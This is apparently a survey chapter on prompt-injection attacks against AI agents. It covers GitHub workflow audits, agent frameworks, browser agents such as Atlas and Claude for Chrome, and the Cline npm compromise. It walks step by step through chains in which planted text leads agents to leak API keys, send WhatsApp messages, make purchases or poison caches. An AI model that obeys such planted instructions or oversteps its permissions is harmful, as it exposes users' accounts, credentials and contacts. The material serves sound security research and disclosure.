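Wang and colleagues started with 1,027 entries in the AI category of GitHub's Marketplace, where developers publish reusable workflow steps called actions, and added eight actions from keyword searches. They then searched GitHub for workflow files that use any of these actions, excluding forks. The result is close to a census of public workflows that use the listed actions, rather than a random sample. It doesn't cover private repositories or workflows that start an agent only by running its command directly.

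| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Workflows examined, in 10,792 repositories | 13,392 |
| Workflows with a tainted path | 881 |
| Reports after removing guarded paths | 519 |
| Judged exploitable | 496 |
| Previously unknown | 343 |
| Given priority for disclosure | 187 |
| Responses from maintainers | 26 |
| Accepted or fixed | 24 |

The researchers based the label "exploitable" on reading the files, and they report no live attacks on these workflows. They reviewed all 519 reports by hand against their description of the attacker and rejected 23, so 95.6% held up. They acknowledge that a path can be hard to exploit in practice, for instance because a secret is missing, the workflow fails when it runs, or the repository has policies that the analysis doesn't cover.

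The count also doesn't depend on which model a workflow uses, although GPT-4o mini was much easier to steer than Claude Opus 4.7 in the live tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

The 95.6% figure is TaintAWI's accuracy. The exploitable cases make up 3.7% of the workflows examined and affect 440 repositories, or 4.1%. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners raised and found 13 real cases.

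In 429 of the 496 cases, the path starts from an issue's title or body, so GitHub's restrictions on pull requests from forks offer no protection. In 391 cases, the attacker could influence a change on GitHub, which may be as minor as a label or a comment. In 307, the path leads to running a command or tool. Only four involve sending data over the network, although a public comment can also disclose data.

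Reading code is much faster than live testing. TaintAWI analysed all 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes, whereas a single GitInject trial on a real runner takes one or two minutes.

### Copied templates

In 393 of the 496 cases, the AI step is `ai-inference`, a GitHub action that sends a prompt to a model and returns text, rather than an agent with tools. The harm in these cases comes from what the workflow does with the text.

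One of the flawed designs came from GitHub's official collection of starter workflows. The workflow asked a model to summarize each new issue in a sentence and posted the summary as a comment. GitHub inserted the summary into a shell command before the shell interpreted it, so certain punctuation in the summary could end the comment early and make the shell run the rest as commands. An attacker who could influence the summary's wording might therefore run commands on the runner, which had access to a token that could edit issues.

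GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary as a variable, which the shell doesn't interpret as code. But repositories that copied the old version keep it until a maintainer replaces it, and 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports concern such copies.

Google's official example for its Gemini command-line agent had a different flaw. The workflow gave Gemini a batch of issues, received a list of issue numbers with suggested labels, and applied those labels. It checked that the labels were valid, but not that the issue numbers belonged to the batch. Text planted in one issue could therefore change the labels on another issue or on a pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted this example or a close variant. Google has since changed the example.

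### Control over who may start the agent

A maintainer can block many of these paths by letting only trusted people start the AI step, but only 21 of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues could analyse offer explicit control over who may invoke them. Even after excluding the 301 analysed actions that turned out not to use a language model, the share is at most 2.9%.

A language model made these classifications from each action's documentation and settings. In a random sample of 100 actions, its classifications matched the researchers' on 95.9% of the fields they checked. The researchers also reviewed the most widely used actions themselves.

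The low share makes the problem look worse for users than it is, because a few actions account for most of the workflows. Anthropic's `claude-code-action`, which has such a control, appears in 5,212 workflows and accounts for 13 of the confirmed cases. GitHub's `ai-inference`, which lacks one, appears in 795 workflows and accounts for 393. The missing control probably explains only part of this difference, since the flawed starter workflow also uses `ai-inference`.

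Maintainers seldom add their own guards. Of the 881 workflows with a tainted path, 335 had an effective guard through the action's settings, and only 56 had one in the workflow's own conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that action developers should restrict access by default.

### Responses from maintainers

Of the 496 exploitable cases, 153 were already known to the community but still unfixed. Among the 343 new ones, the researchers prioritized 187 whose repositories had at least one star or one successful workflow run. The remaining 156 had neither, so some of those workflows may never have worked or exposed anything.

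In 102 of the 187 cases, the repository offered no private way to report a vulnerability. The researchers asked the maintainers to set one up and withheld the technical details in the meantime. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. The paper lists the other two responses, about OpenAI's labeller and Google's example, as acknowledgements.

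The 24 cases are better evidence than the manual review alone, because people who know the repositories agreed that there was a problem. The lack of replies in the other cases is hard to interpret, because some of those repositories have only a few stars and their owners may no longer read reports.

### Three agent frameworks

Google's workflow checked the labels in the model's answer but left another part unchecked. Mellafe Zuvic looked for the same kind of gap in agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. He audited LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read specific saved versions of the public code so that others can examine the same lines. For each framework, he asked whether any code checks a call's actual argument values before it runs and blocks the call unless it can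 tell that they are allowed.

When a model calls a tool, LangChain looks up the tool's name in a table, generally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but the functions' return values don't block it. LlamaIndex also looks up the name and passes the model's arguments to the tool. If no tool has that name, LlamaIndex returns an error to the model and raises no security alert.

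Stripe's toolkit has tighter limits, because a developer can choose which actions are available and use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the values the model supplied, including the amount, the customer and the web address a payer is redirected to after paying.

All three frameworks therefore provide capability gating, and none provides per-call authorization by default. The difference is in what each decision takes into account:

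capability gating = g(tool)

per-call authorization = d(tool, arguments, context)

Mellafe Zuvic gives the example of a tool that changes a merchant's payout account. A call that names the merchant's own account and one that names an attacker's account use the same tool, so g returns the same result for both. The function d can distinguish the two calls if it has the operator's list of verified accounts.

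Mellafe Zuvic tested a LangChain agent with a simulated merchant, replacing the model with a fixed output that proposed the attacker's account. LangChain executed the call and changed the account. A similar test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Because no model took part, the tests show that the call executes once it is proposed, but they don't measure how often a model would propose it.

### Responsibility for the missing check

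The frameworks' documented designs leave this check to the integrator, the developer who builds an application with them. This is reasonable because a merchant knows which payout accounts are legitimate, while LangChain's developers don't and so couldn't ship the list. Integrators can add human approval in both LangChain and LlamaIndex, or put the check inside the tool, as Quarkslab did when it repaired its medical assistant.

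Mellafe Zuvic largely accepts this division of work. He presents his findings as a case for stronger defaults and doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the frameworks. An application becomes a confused deputy only if its integrator gives the agent a tool with side effects and treats the model's tool-call arguments as sufficient authority. He did not count how many applications do this or audit the software on Stripe's servers, which may contain further checks.

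Even if a framework's developers don't know which accounts should be permitted, the framework can require integrators to specify them. It could block any tool marked as changing something until the integrator supplies a rule for the tool's arguments. The GitHub audit gives this idea some indirect support, since far more workflows had a guard provided by the action than one written by the maintainer. But those guards control who may start an agent, which is generally easier to specify than which arguments are acceptable. Requiring rules for every tool might also lead hurried developers to write rules that allow everything.

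Mellafe Zuvic also proposes a control called ScopeGate, so he has an interest in finding that the frameworks lack one. That interest is less of a concern than it would be for a private test, because his central finding is easy to check in the public code.

### The Browser Use review

An earlier audit found a faulty check on an argument's value. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) reviewed the code of Browser Use, the open-source browser agent that Shapira and colleagues also attacked. A developer can give Browser Use a list of allowed domains, and it checks each address against the list before opening it.

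A web address can contain login details before the site's name, and the software could mistake those details for the name. An attacker could therefore write an address that appeared to belong to an allowed site but sent the browser elsewhere, including to private services on the agent's own network. The developers fixed this in version 0.1.45, released in early May 2025.

Severity ratings for the flaw differ. OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) rates it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 4.0 (medium). A reviewer can confirm from the code that the check fails, but the harm depends on what the agent can access in a particular installation.

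The review's other main finding was that an attacker could obtain passwords that Browser Use kept out of the model's context. Browser Use gave the model placeholders and replaced each one with the real password when the agent typed it into a page. An instruction planted on a page could make the agent type the placeholder into an attacker's site, where the software would fill in the real password.

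Mudryi and colleagues built a working demonstration using GPT-4o, made-up credentials, and instructions placed in a GitHub issue, so this part of their evidence does not rest on reading code alone. They give no success rate, and they report a fix only for the domain check.

### Changes to Browser Use since the review

Later versions let a developer tie each password to particular sites. For the versions before 1.0, Browser Use's *Sensitive Data* describes this as optional and recommends restricting which sites the agent may visit. A developer who did neither remained exposed to the 2025 attack.

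The protections have also had new flaws. According to Aikido, a security company that keeps a vulnerability database, versions 0.7.8 to 0.11.0 could send real passwords to the model, which the placeholders were supposed to prevent. Aikido also lists a group of flaws in versions 0.7.0 to 0.12.6, including a tool that could switch off the list of allowed domains without warning. The developers fixed that group in version 0.12.7, released in May 2026.

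Version 1.0, released in November 2026, replaced the placeholders with a function that takes a password's name and types the password. If the developer has tied the password to a site, the function checks the address of the part of the page that will receive it, and types nothing if it can't determine that address. This should stop the 2025 attack in its original form. But the agent now operates the browser by writing and running Python code, and Browser Use warns that this code can read the passwords directly. It recommends running untrusted tasks in a container or virtual machine, which helps protect the rest of the computer but not a password that the developer has given to the agent inside it.

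The list of allowed domains also remains a partial control. Zunic (2026), in *browser-use 1.0.8*, describes it as "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox". Most configurations block the agent from opening a page on a forbidden site, but the software doesn't filter the requests that an allowed page sends to other servers for images, embedded pages or data.

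## Researchers' demonstrations against deployed agents

Outsiders can't read the code of most commercial agents, so researchers attack the finished products. A successful demonstration shows the whole attack, from the planted text to its effect on an account or a repository, which a code audit or a simulated benchmark doesn't do. Most of the products described here had filters, confirmation prompts or other safeguards, and the researchers bypassed many of them.

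### The same-origin policy

Browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington. It prevents a script on one site's page from reading another site's data, so a person can have a bank account open in one tab and an unsafe site in the next. It also stops an attacker's page from reading the unpredictable value that a bank puts in its forms to prevent cross-site request forgery.

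Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page w as

o(w) = (scheme, host name, port).

A page's origin consists of its scheme, usually http or https; its host name, which identifies the site; and its port, a number for a particular service on the site's server. Two pages in different folders of the same site have the same origin. Changing http to https, dropping "www" from the host name, or using port 8080 instead of port 80 gives a different origin. When a script on one page requests data from another, the browser allows it only if the two pages have the same origin.

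The browser can make this comparison because it labels each script with the origin of the page that runs it. A browser agent has no single origin. It reads a page from one site, keeps the text in its context, and may later type some of it into a page from another site. The browser treats this like a person copying text between two tabs, which the policy has always allowed because the person chose to do it.

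The agent can also act on other sites with the user's cookies. If text on one site can steer what the agent does on another, whoever wrote that text gains much of the cross-site access that the same-origin policy denies to scripts.

An agent can carry data between sites even without an attacker. Suppose a page contains a text box and an embedded page from another site, and the user asks the agent to fill the text box with a summary of everything on the page. If the summary covers the embedded page, the outer site receives data that the browser's same-origin policy stops its own scripts from reading. Wang, Chen and colleagues call this a passive violation, and they call it proactive when an attacker plants an instruction on the receiving page. They tested five agentic browsers and six language models, mostly on artificial pages, and found violations throughout.

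### Access across sites in seven browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven browser agents in late January and early February 2026. They built test websites and asked each agent to read and act on them. They tested OpenAI's Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate pages.

| Agent | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads other sites' open tabs | Types into a page when the user asks |
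|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
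| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data across sites in this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read another site's content and enter it somewhere else. Four of the seven products could do both: Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Copilot could read tabs from other sites freely but could not type into a page. Firefox gave its agent only the text of the outer page, after the user clicked a button, which made it the least risky and least capable of the seven.

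Roesner and Kohlbrenner used Atlas in Agent Mode to steal data across sites. The attacker's page embedded a page from another site, and the agent entered a summary of both pages into a form that submitted automatically. The attack also worked when an embedded page took content from the page around it. This second version is more realistic because an email site could embed a malicious advertisement, while sites with private data usually restrict other sites from embedding them.

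The result is weaker evidence of how easily a stranger could start such a theft. In the researchers' basic test of page instructions, the user prompted the agent to follow the instructions on the page. Atlas did so, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reply, in effect, that they did not aim to develop injections, since other researchers had already shown many that worked.

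The researchers also found that some agents mixed information from different sites in their memory of past conversations. Comet, for example, correctly listed the animals that a fictional Alice had mentioned on several earlier test pages, but a false statement on one of those pages could have entered the list too. The researchers suggest that a fake banking site could similarly leave a false phone number in an agent's memory without planting any instruction, and that the agent might later give it as the real bank's number.

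Microsoft partly funded this research through gifts, and its Copilot was among the more restricted agents. The paper describes its test pages and prompts, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

### Trail of Bits' four trust zones

In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which divides a browser agent and its surroundings into four trust zones.

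- The chat context contains the conversation, the agent loop and other data that the agent's software keeps on the user's machine.
- Third-party servers run the language model when another company provides it.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' websites and documents.

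Each tool moves data between zones. Moving it without adequate controls is a violation, and the firm distinguishes four kinds.

| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | Fetching a page that contains an attacker's instructions |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From a browsing origin into the chat context, and often on to third-party servers | Reading a page from the user's logged-in account |
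| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat context into a browsing origin | Logging the user in to a site |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat context to the external network | Requesting an address that contains private data |

INJECTION alone lets an attacker put false information into the agent's answer. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker leak the conversation, and adding CTX_IN as well lets them leak data from the user's accounts. These three correspond closely to Willison's lethal trifecta of untrusted content, outside communication and private data. REV_CTX_IN, which the trifecta leaves out, lets an attacker change the state of the user's browser without stealing anything.

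### Login links, leaked data and browsing history

Two of Trail of Bits' attacks depend on REV_CTX_IN. In one, a web page contained a planted instruction and a one-click login link for the attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link, which signed the user's browser in to that account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account was their own.

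In this attack, the agent only makes one request to read a page. The attack needs none of the user's existing permissions, since the code in the link comes from the attacker. The harm depends on what the user does afterwards, perhaps hours later, so a check that looks only for data leaving the browser would not detect the attack when the agent opens the link.

The other attack targets the user's browsing history. Some browsers add the pages an agent opens to this history, or give the agent a tool for doing so. A planted instruction can therefore make the agent fill the history with visits to illegal sites. An employer or investigator who later examined the history might well attribute those visits to the user.

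In a third attack, the firm stole data from a site where the user had logged in. The planted text told the agent to open that site, find the user's name on the page, build a web address containing the name, and request that address. When the agent opened the site, the browser automatically attached the user's cookies. The request for the new address then leaked the name. OpenAI's link check targets this kind of leak.

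Trail of Bits considers this functionally identical to cross-site request forgery. However, the agent also reads the response and can pass it on to the attacker. In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy normally stops an attacker's page from reading the response to a request it forges.

The data can also come from a page that doesn't require a login. In one variant, the agent searched the web for nearby restaurants, inferred the user's city from the personalized results, and put the city's name in an address. Each step would look reasonable in a transcript of a travel-planning task.

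The planted text can also be on the same site as the private data. The researchers sent a direct message on Instagram that contained instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent followed those instructions and retrieved contact names and parts of other messages. It could send this data out in a web request or, if it had a tool for using the page, through Instagram's own chat. Extending the same-origin policy to agents, as the firm proposes, would not by itself stop a leak that stays within Instagram.

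Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers it attacked, because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. Readers therefore can't check whether a particular product was vulnerable or has changed since. The firm also gives no success rates, although it says the models' training was not a real obstacle in practice.

### Messages to a user's WhatsApp contacts

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on OpenAI's Atlas that the security company presented at Black Hat in August 2026. The researchers considered Atlas the best protected agentic browser they had tested.

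1. The attacker posted a comment under a popular post on X.
2. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from that thread.
3. Atlas read the comment and went to the attacker's website.
4. The website presented the attacker's instructions as tasks that were part of the signup.
5. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user had already logged in, read the contact list and sent a message to every contact.

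The researchers call this technique intent collision, because the agent combines the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan. It closely resembles the task-aligned injections that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2025. Zenity Labs also calls the attack "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click anything, though they do have to ask for something that leads the agent to the comment.

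WhatsApp worked normally, and its encryption remained intact. It received the messages from a valid session, as if the user had typed them. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, each message asked the recipient to sign up for the newsletter too. A recipient who passed that request to their own agent could start the chain again, so the messages could reach more people with each round. Recipients would also have reason to trust the message because it came from someone they knew.

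### A purchase through a second agent

The second attack started with a similar comment on X. Atlas opened Amazon in the user's session, put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It then stopped at the final purchase button. Zenity Labs attributes this to a fixed limit in Atlas's code, which the researchers could not get around in a couple of days.

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can order the items in a customer's cart. Atlas asked Rufus to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. The researchers did not have to plant any instruction for Rufus, because placing an order when a customer asks is one of its normal functions.

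OpenAI did not permit Atlas to complete a purchase, but Amazon permitted Rufus to. If P again stands for the permission relation,

(Atlas, purchase) ∉ P and (Rufus, purchase) ∈ P.

This meets the narrow confused-deputy condition, with Atlas in the position of the employee who asks for the salaries. But here the condition depends on the rules of two companies, and neither company enforced both. OpenAI's limit existed only inside Atlas. Amazon received a request from a customer's valid session to order the items in that customer's own cart, which the customer was allowed to do, so a check on the customer's permissions would have approved the order.

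OpenAI had blocked purchases made by pressing the button, but this tool call only sent a chat message, and Amazon's software then created the order. A check on the message's text might have caught this purchase, because the message asked for it. But a general browser agent visits many sites that have their own assistants, and its developer can't know in advance what each assistant will do on request.

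In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, a single monitor could have covered both agents because they were part of one system. Atlas and Rufus belonged to different companies and communicated through a web page's text box, which has no field for a limit such as "this agent may not buy anything".

Rufus's confirmation said an Xbox would arrive on Monday, although the order was actually for a tablet. If Atlas had relied on that confirmation to tell the user what had happened, it would have misdescribed a purchase the user had not requested.

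### OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses to Zenity

Zenity Labs reported both attacks to OpenAI on January 11, 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report on February 17 and described "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". The researchers say there is no patch because the attacks use the agent's intended ability to read web pages and act on them.

OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and that the same protections now apply to browsing in its newer ChatGPT app, according to Gulf News. The researchers' and OpenAI's statements can both be true, since better training and filters may make an attack fail more often without ruling it out. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI gives success rates from before and after the updates. OpenAI had already announced that it would discontinue Atlas on August 9, days after the presentation,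 and move to a Chrome extension and its desktop app.

Zenity also attacked Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, which took effect when the user asked Claude to summarize the latest emails. Claude then ran the attacker's script in the user's browser. The script could copy the inbox to another server and share every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker.

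The researchers then used the inbox to take over accounts on Slack and X. The attacker starts a sign-in or password reset, the service emails a verification code to the user, and the agent finds the code and sends it to the attacker. Slack and X treat access to the inbox as proof of identity, so an agent that can read the user's mail can affect accounts it has never accessed.

Anthropic classified the reports, from December 2025 and January 2026, as "informative", a category companies generally use for reports they don't treat as vulnerabilities to fix. Other vendors patched their products quickly, according to Zenity (2026).

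### Agents in GitHub workflows

On GitHub, unlike on X, submitting the text can itself start the agent.

In December 2025 Aikido, which sells code-scanning software, published this pattern under the name PromptPwnd. It found workflows that put text from issues or pull requests into the prompt of an agent with access to secrets and tools. One was in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue there, and doing so started an issue-sorting agent that had access to a repository token and an API key. In its own test environment, Aikido got the agent to write such credentials into the text of the issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

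Four months later, the security engineer Aonan Guan published a similar attack on three agents, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called it Comment and Control, after "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct machines they have compromised. GitHub is the channel in this attack because it carries both the attacker's instructions and the stolen credentials.

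The first agent was Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws. Its software inserted the pull request's title into the prompt, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Guan opened a pull request with instructions in its title. The agent ran commands on the runner, found an Anthropic API key and the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and published them in a comment as if they were a review finding.

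By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, and this attack doesn't work where that protection is in place. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's account, notes that some repositories remove the protection, for example by using the `pull_request_target` event. The protection does not apply to the second attack, which used an issue instead of a pull request.

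In that attack, Guan put instructions in an issue's title and comments. Google's Gemini CLI Action read them and posted its own API key as a public comment. Unlike a `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which expires with its job, such a key can stay useful to an attacker long after the run.

The third agent, GitHub's Copilot, started only after someone at the project assigned the issue to it. Guan put his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub's normal display hides, so the person assigning it saw only a harmless request. Copilot then added a file containing four encoded credentials to a pull request. Requiring a person to assign the issue offered little protection because that person didn't see the instructions Copilot received.

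### Bounties and fixes for Comment and Control

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, all three companies confirmed the findings but made fairly limited changes.

| Company | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10), blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
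| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | Called the problem a known architectural limitation |

Anthropic also stated that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", so maintainers would have to ensure that only trusted people's pull requests reach it. Guan told SecurityWeek that his method would still work in principle with different text, although he had not tried a full attack after the change. He argues that a review agent shouldn't have such broad access to tools at all.

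Google's protective instructions may lower the attack's success rate, but they enter the same context as the attacker's text and leave the agent's tools unchanged.

GitHub first closed the report, saying the issue was already known and posed no significant security risk. It reopened the case after Guan provided more evidence. In March 2026, it published plans for GitHub Actions that include limiting which jobs receive a secret and restricting outgoing network connections, as Techzine reports.

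None of the companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Maintainers often rely on these notices to know when to update, so some may still be using an older version.

### GitLost

In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service in which an agent carries out workflow instructions that maintainers write in ordinary language. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents.

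Levi attacked a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi filed an issue in a public repository, worded as a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the introductory file from a public repository and from a private one, and posted the contents of both in a public comment.

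Once the issue was filed, nobody at the organisation had to do anything for the leak to happen. The outsider could not read the private repository, but the agent could, and anyone could read the agent's comment. This fits the narrow definition of a confused deputy more closely than most of the other cases do.

The attack requires permission to read other repositories, since an agent limited to GitHub's automatic token could not have fetched the private file. Someone might reasonably grant wider access so that an agent can answer questions involving several projects. The risk comes from giving this access to an agent that strangers can address and that has a tool for publishing its answers.

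Before Levi's test, GitHub had built safeguards meant to prevent such leaks. Levi links to the workflow run and the issue in his own test repository, so readers can check that the chain ran on GitHub's real service. He had set up the private file for the test, which does not show how many organisations use a similar configuration.

### Setup instructions that fetch remote code

A repository can also lead an agent to run an attacker's code even when that code isn't in the repository. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network. The demonstration targets coding agents such as Claude Code that run on a developer's computer.

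The attacker publishes a repository with ordinary-looking setup instructions. A developer asks an agent to set up the project, and the agent installs the package and tries to use it. The package is designed to fail the first time, with an error message that recommends an initialization command. The agent runs this command, which retrieves and executes further instructions from a source the attacker controls. The attacker can then control the computer remotely with the developer's permissions.

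Nothing in the repository is openly malicious, so even a person or scanner that reads every file may miss the attack. The attacker can also serve harmless instructions while people examine the project and replace them later. The agent receives the command it ran and the output, but not necessarily the instructions that the command retrieved.

This attack can work even when the agent obeys its user. The user wants a working project, and running a recommended command after an error is a normal way to get one. A hurried developer might do the same by hand, but an agent makes the attack easier because it can run the command without anyone considering whether to trust the source, and the developer may see only a message that setup has finished.

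Help Net Security reports no response from Anthropic or any other vendor. It is also unclear who could fix the problem, since package managers and shells run remote code for many legitimate projects.

### The cases compared

| Demonstration | Who could write the text | What started the agent | Authority it used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, login link | The owner of a web page | A request for a summary | The attacker's login code, in the user's browser | The user is signed in to the attacker's account |
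| Trail of Bits, data leak | Anyone who can publish a page | A request for a summary | The user's session cookies | Private data leaves in a requested address |
| Zenity Labs, WhatsApp | Anyone who can comment on X | A request to sign up for a newsletter | The user's WhatsApp session | A message to every contact |
| Zenity Labs, Amazon | Anyone who can comment on X | A similar request | The user's Amazon session, with Rufus placing the order | A delivery to the attacker's address |
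| PromptPwnd, Gemini CLI | Anyone with a GitHub account | A new issue | The workflow's token and API key | Credentials in the issue |
| Comment and Control, Claude and Gemini | Outside contributors | A pull request, or an issue and comments | The workflow's secrets | Credentials in a comment |
| Comment and Control, Copilot | Anyone who can open an issue | A person assigning the issue | Credentials on the agent's runner | Credentials in a pull request |
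| GitLost | Anyone with a GitHub account | Automatic assignment of the issue | Read access to private repositories | A private file in a public comment |
| 0DIN | The repository's owner | A request to set up the project | The developer's account on the computer | Remote control of the computer |

In most of these cases, the stolen data or unwanted action passed through a feature the product needs, such as comments, chat messages or page requests. Vendors can't simply remove these features, which helps explain why several changed the prompt or blocked a single command instead.

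### Possible attacks and frequent attacks

A demonstration proves that an attack chain can work in one configuration on one date. It is stronger evidence of a weakness than a benchmark is, because the attempt, its execution and the resulting harm all occur in the same system. It does not show how often the attack succeeds, since an attack that works every time and one that works once in 500 attempts can produce the same video.

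Researchers can also revise their text until an attack succeeds, and they have little reason to report which products or settings resisted it. Zenity reports that its attacks reached every major agentic browser it tested, but not every attack necessarily worked on every browser. The products also change quickly. Atlas's planned shutdown came within days of the Black Hat presentation, and Google had changed the Gemini CLI workflow before Aikido's findings became widely known.

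Many of these findings come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Zenity says it announced $125 million in new funding and launched a security service in the week of its presentation. Noma and Aikido also sell security software, and Trail of Bits sells security reviews. These companies have a reason to choose dramatic examples and to present a weakness as universal. Their technical results can still be correct, and confirmations from the affected vendors support several of them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who sell no such product, independently found that four browser agents could carry data between sites.

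These demonstrations cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed, because none of the researchers counted the ordinary sessions in which agents read planted text, including those in which the agents ignored it.

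## Incidents on real systems

On February 17, 2026, an unknown party published a version of the coding agent Cline that also installed a second AI agent on users' computers. The attack probably began three weeks earlier with the title of a GitHub issue. It is unusually well documented, but the evidence for part of the chain of events is circumstantial. In three other cases from 2026, AI models made unwanted calls on the live internet even though no attacker had planted anything for them to read.

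### From an issue title to a publishing credential

Cline is open source, and its makers distribute it as a code editor extension and as a command-line program on npm. On December 21, 2025, they added an issue-sorting workflow to their repository. It ran Anthropic's Claude on every new issue and inserted the issue's title into the prompt. Rizwan (2026) writes in *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident, that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. He compares this to giving every GitHub user a command line on the runner.

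The job's token could read the repository and edit issues, but it couldn't push code. The publishing credentials were in another workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night. In *Clinejection* (2026), Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, described how an attacker could get from one workflow to the other.

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a package.
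2. The agent runs the install command, and the package's install script runs on the runner.
3. The script replaces files in the repository's cache. All workflows on the default branch can read and write this cache, including those that never use it.
4. The nightly release workflow starts at about 2 a.m. UTC and loads the altered files from the cache.
5. Code in those files copies the workflow's publishing credentials to the attacker.
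6. The attacker publishes a new version of Cline, and users install it.

As in the earlier example of a comment that starts a deployment, the workflow has a permission that the agent lacks. But here the workflow runs every night regardless of the agent's call, which only changes the files that the workflow loads. A maintainer who listed the workflows that an install command could start would have found none and missed the effect.

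The chain also depended on decisions at other companies. Khan writes that such cache attacks were much harder until November 20, 2025, when GitHub changed how promptly it clears old cache entries. Cline introduced its agent a month later. The two extension marketplaces issue tokens for a publisher, and npm issues them for a package. Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for test and finished releases, so the credentials for test releases could also publish finished ones.

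### The report, the disclosure and the release

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's reporting system and by email. He tried three more times over the next five weeks and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Cline replaced the marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. According to Rizwan, the maintainers checked the result on an npm management page, which listed no active tokens because it didn't show the exposed one. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the marketplaces. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token.

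The npm token still worked on February 17. The unauthorized version 2.3.0 was released at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, according to Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Cline published a clean version almost eight hours later, at 11:23 a.m. The security company StepSecurity had flagged the unauthorized release within 14 minutes, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). One warning sign was that a user account had published it, whereas earlier versions came from an automated GitHub process.

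Cline had removed the issue-sorting agent eight days before the release. This prevented new attacks through issue titles, but the stolen token still worked. Cline could have stopped this release by deleting the right token on February 9.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tried only the first part of the chain, on a mirror of the repository with his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the install command in every attempt, although he doesn't say how many he made. In a later update, excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), he stresses that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. He had used the cache technique successfully in other projects, but for Cline he only described it.

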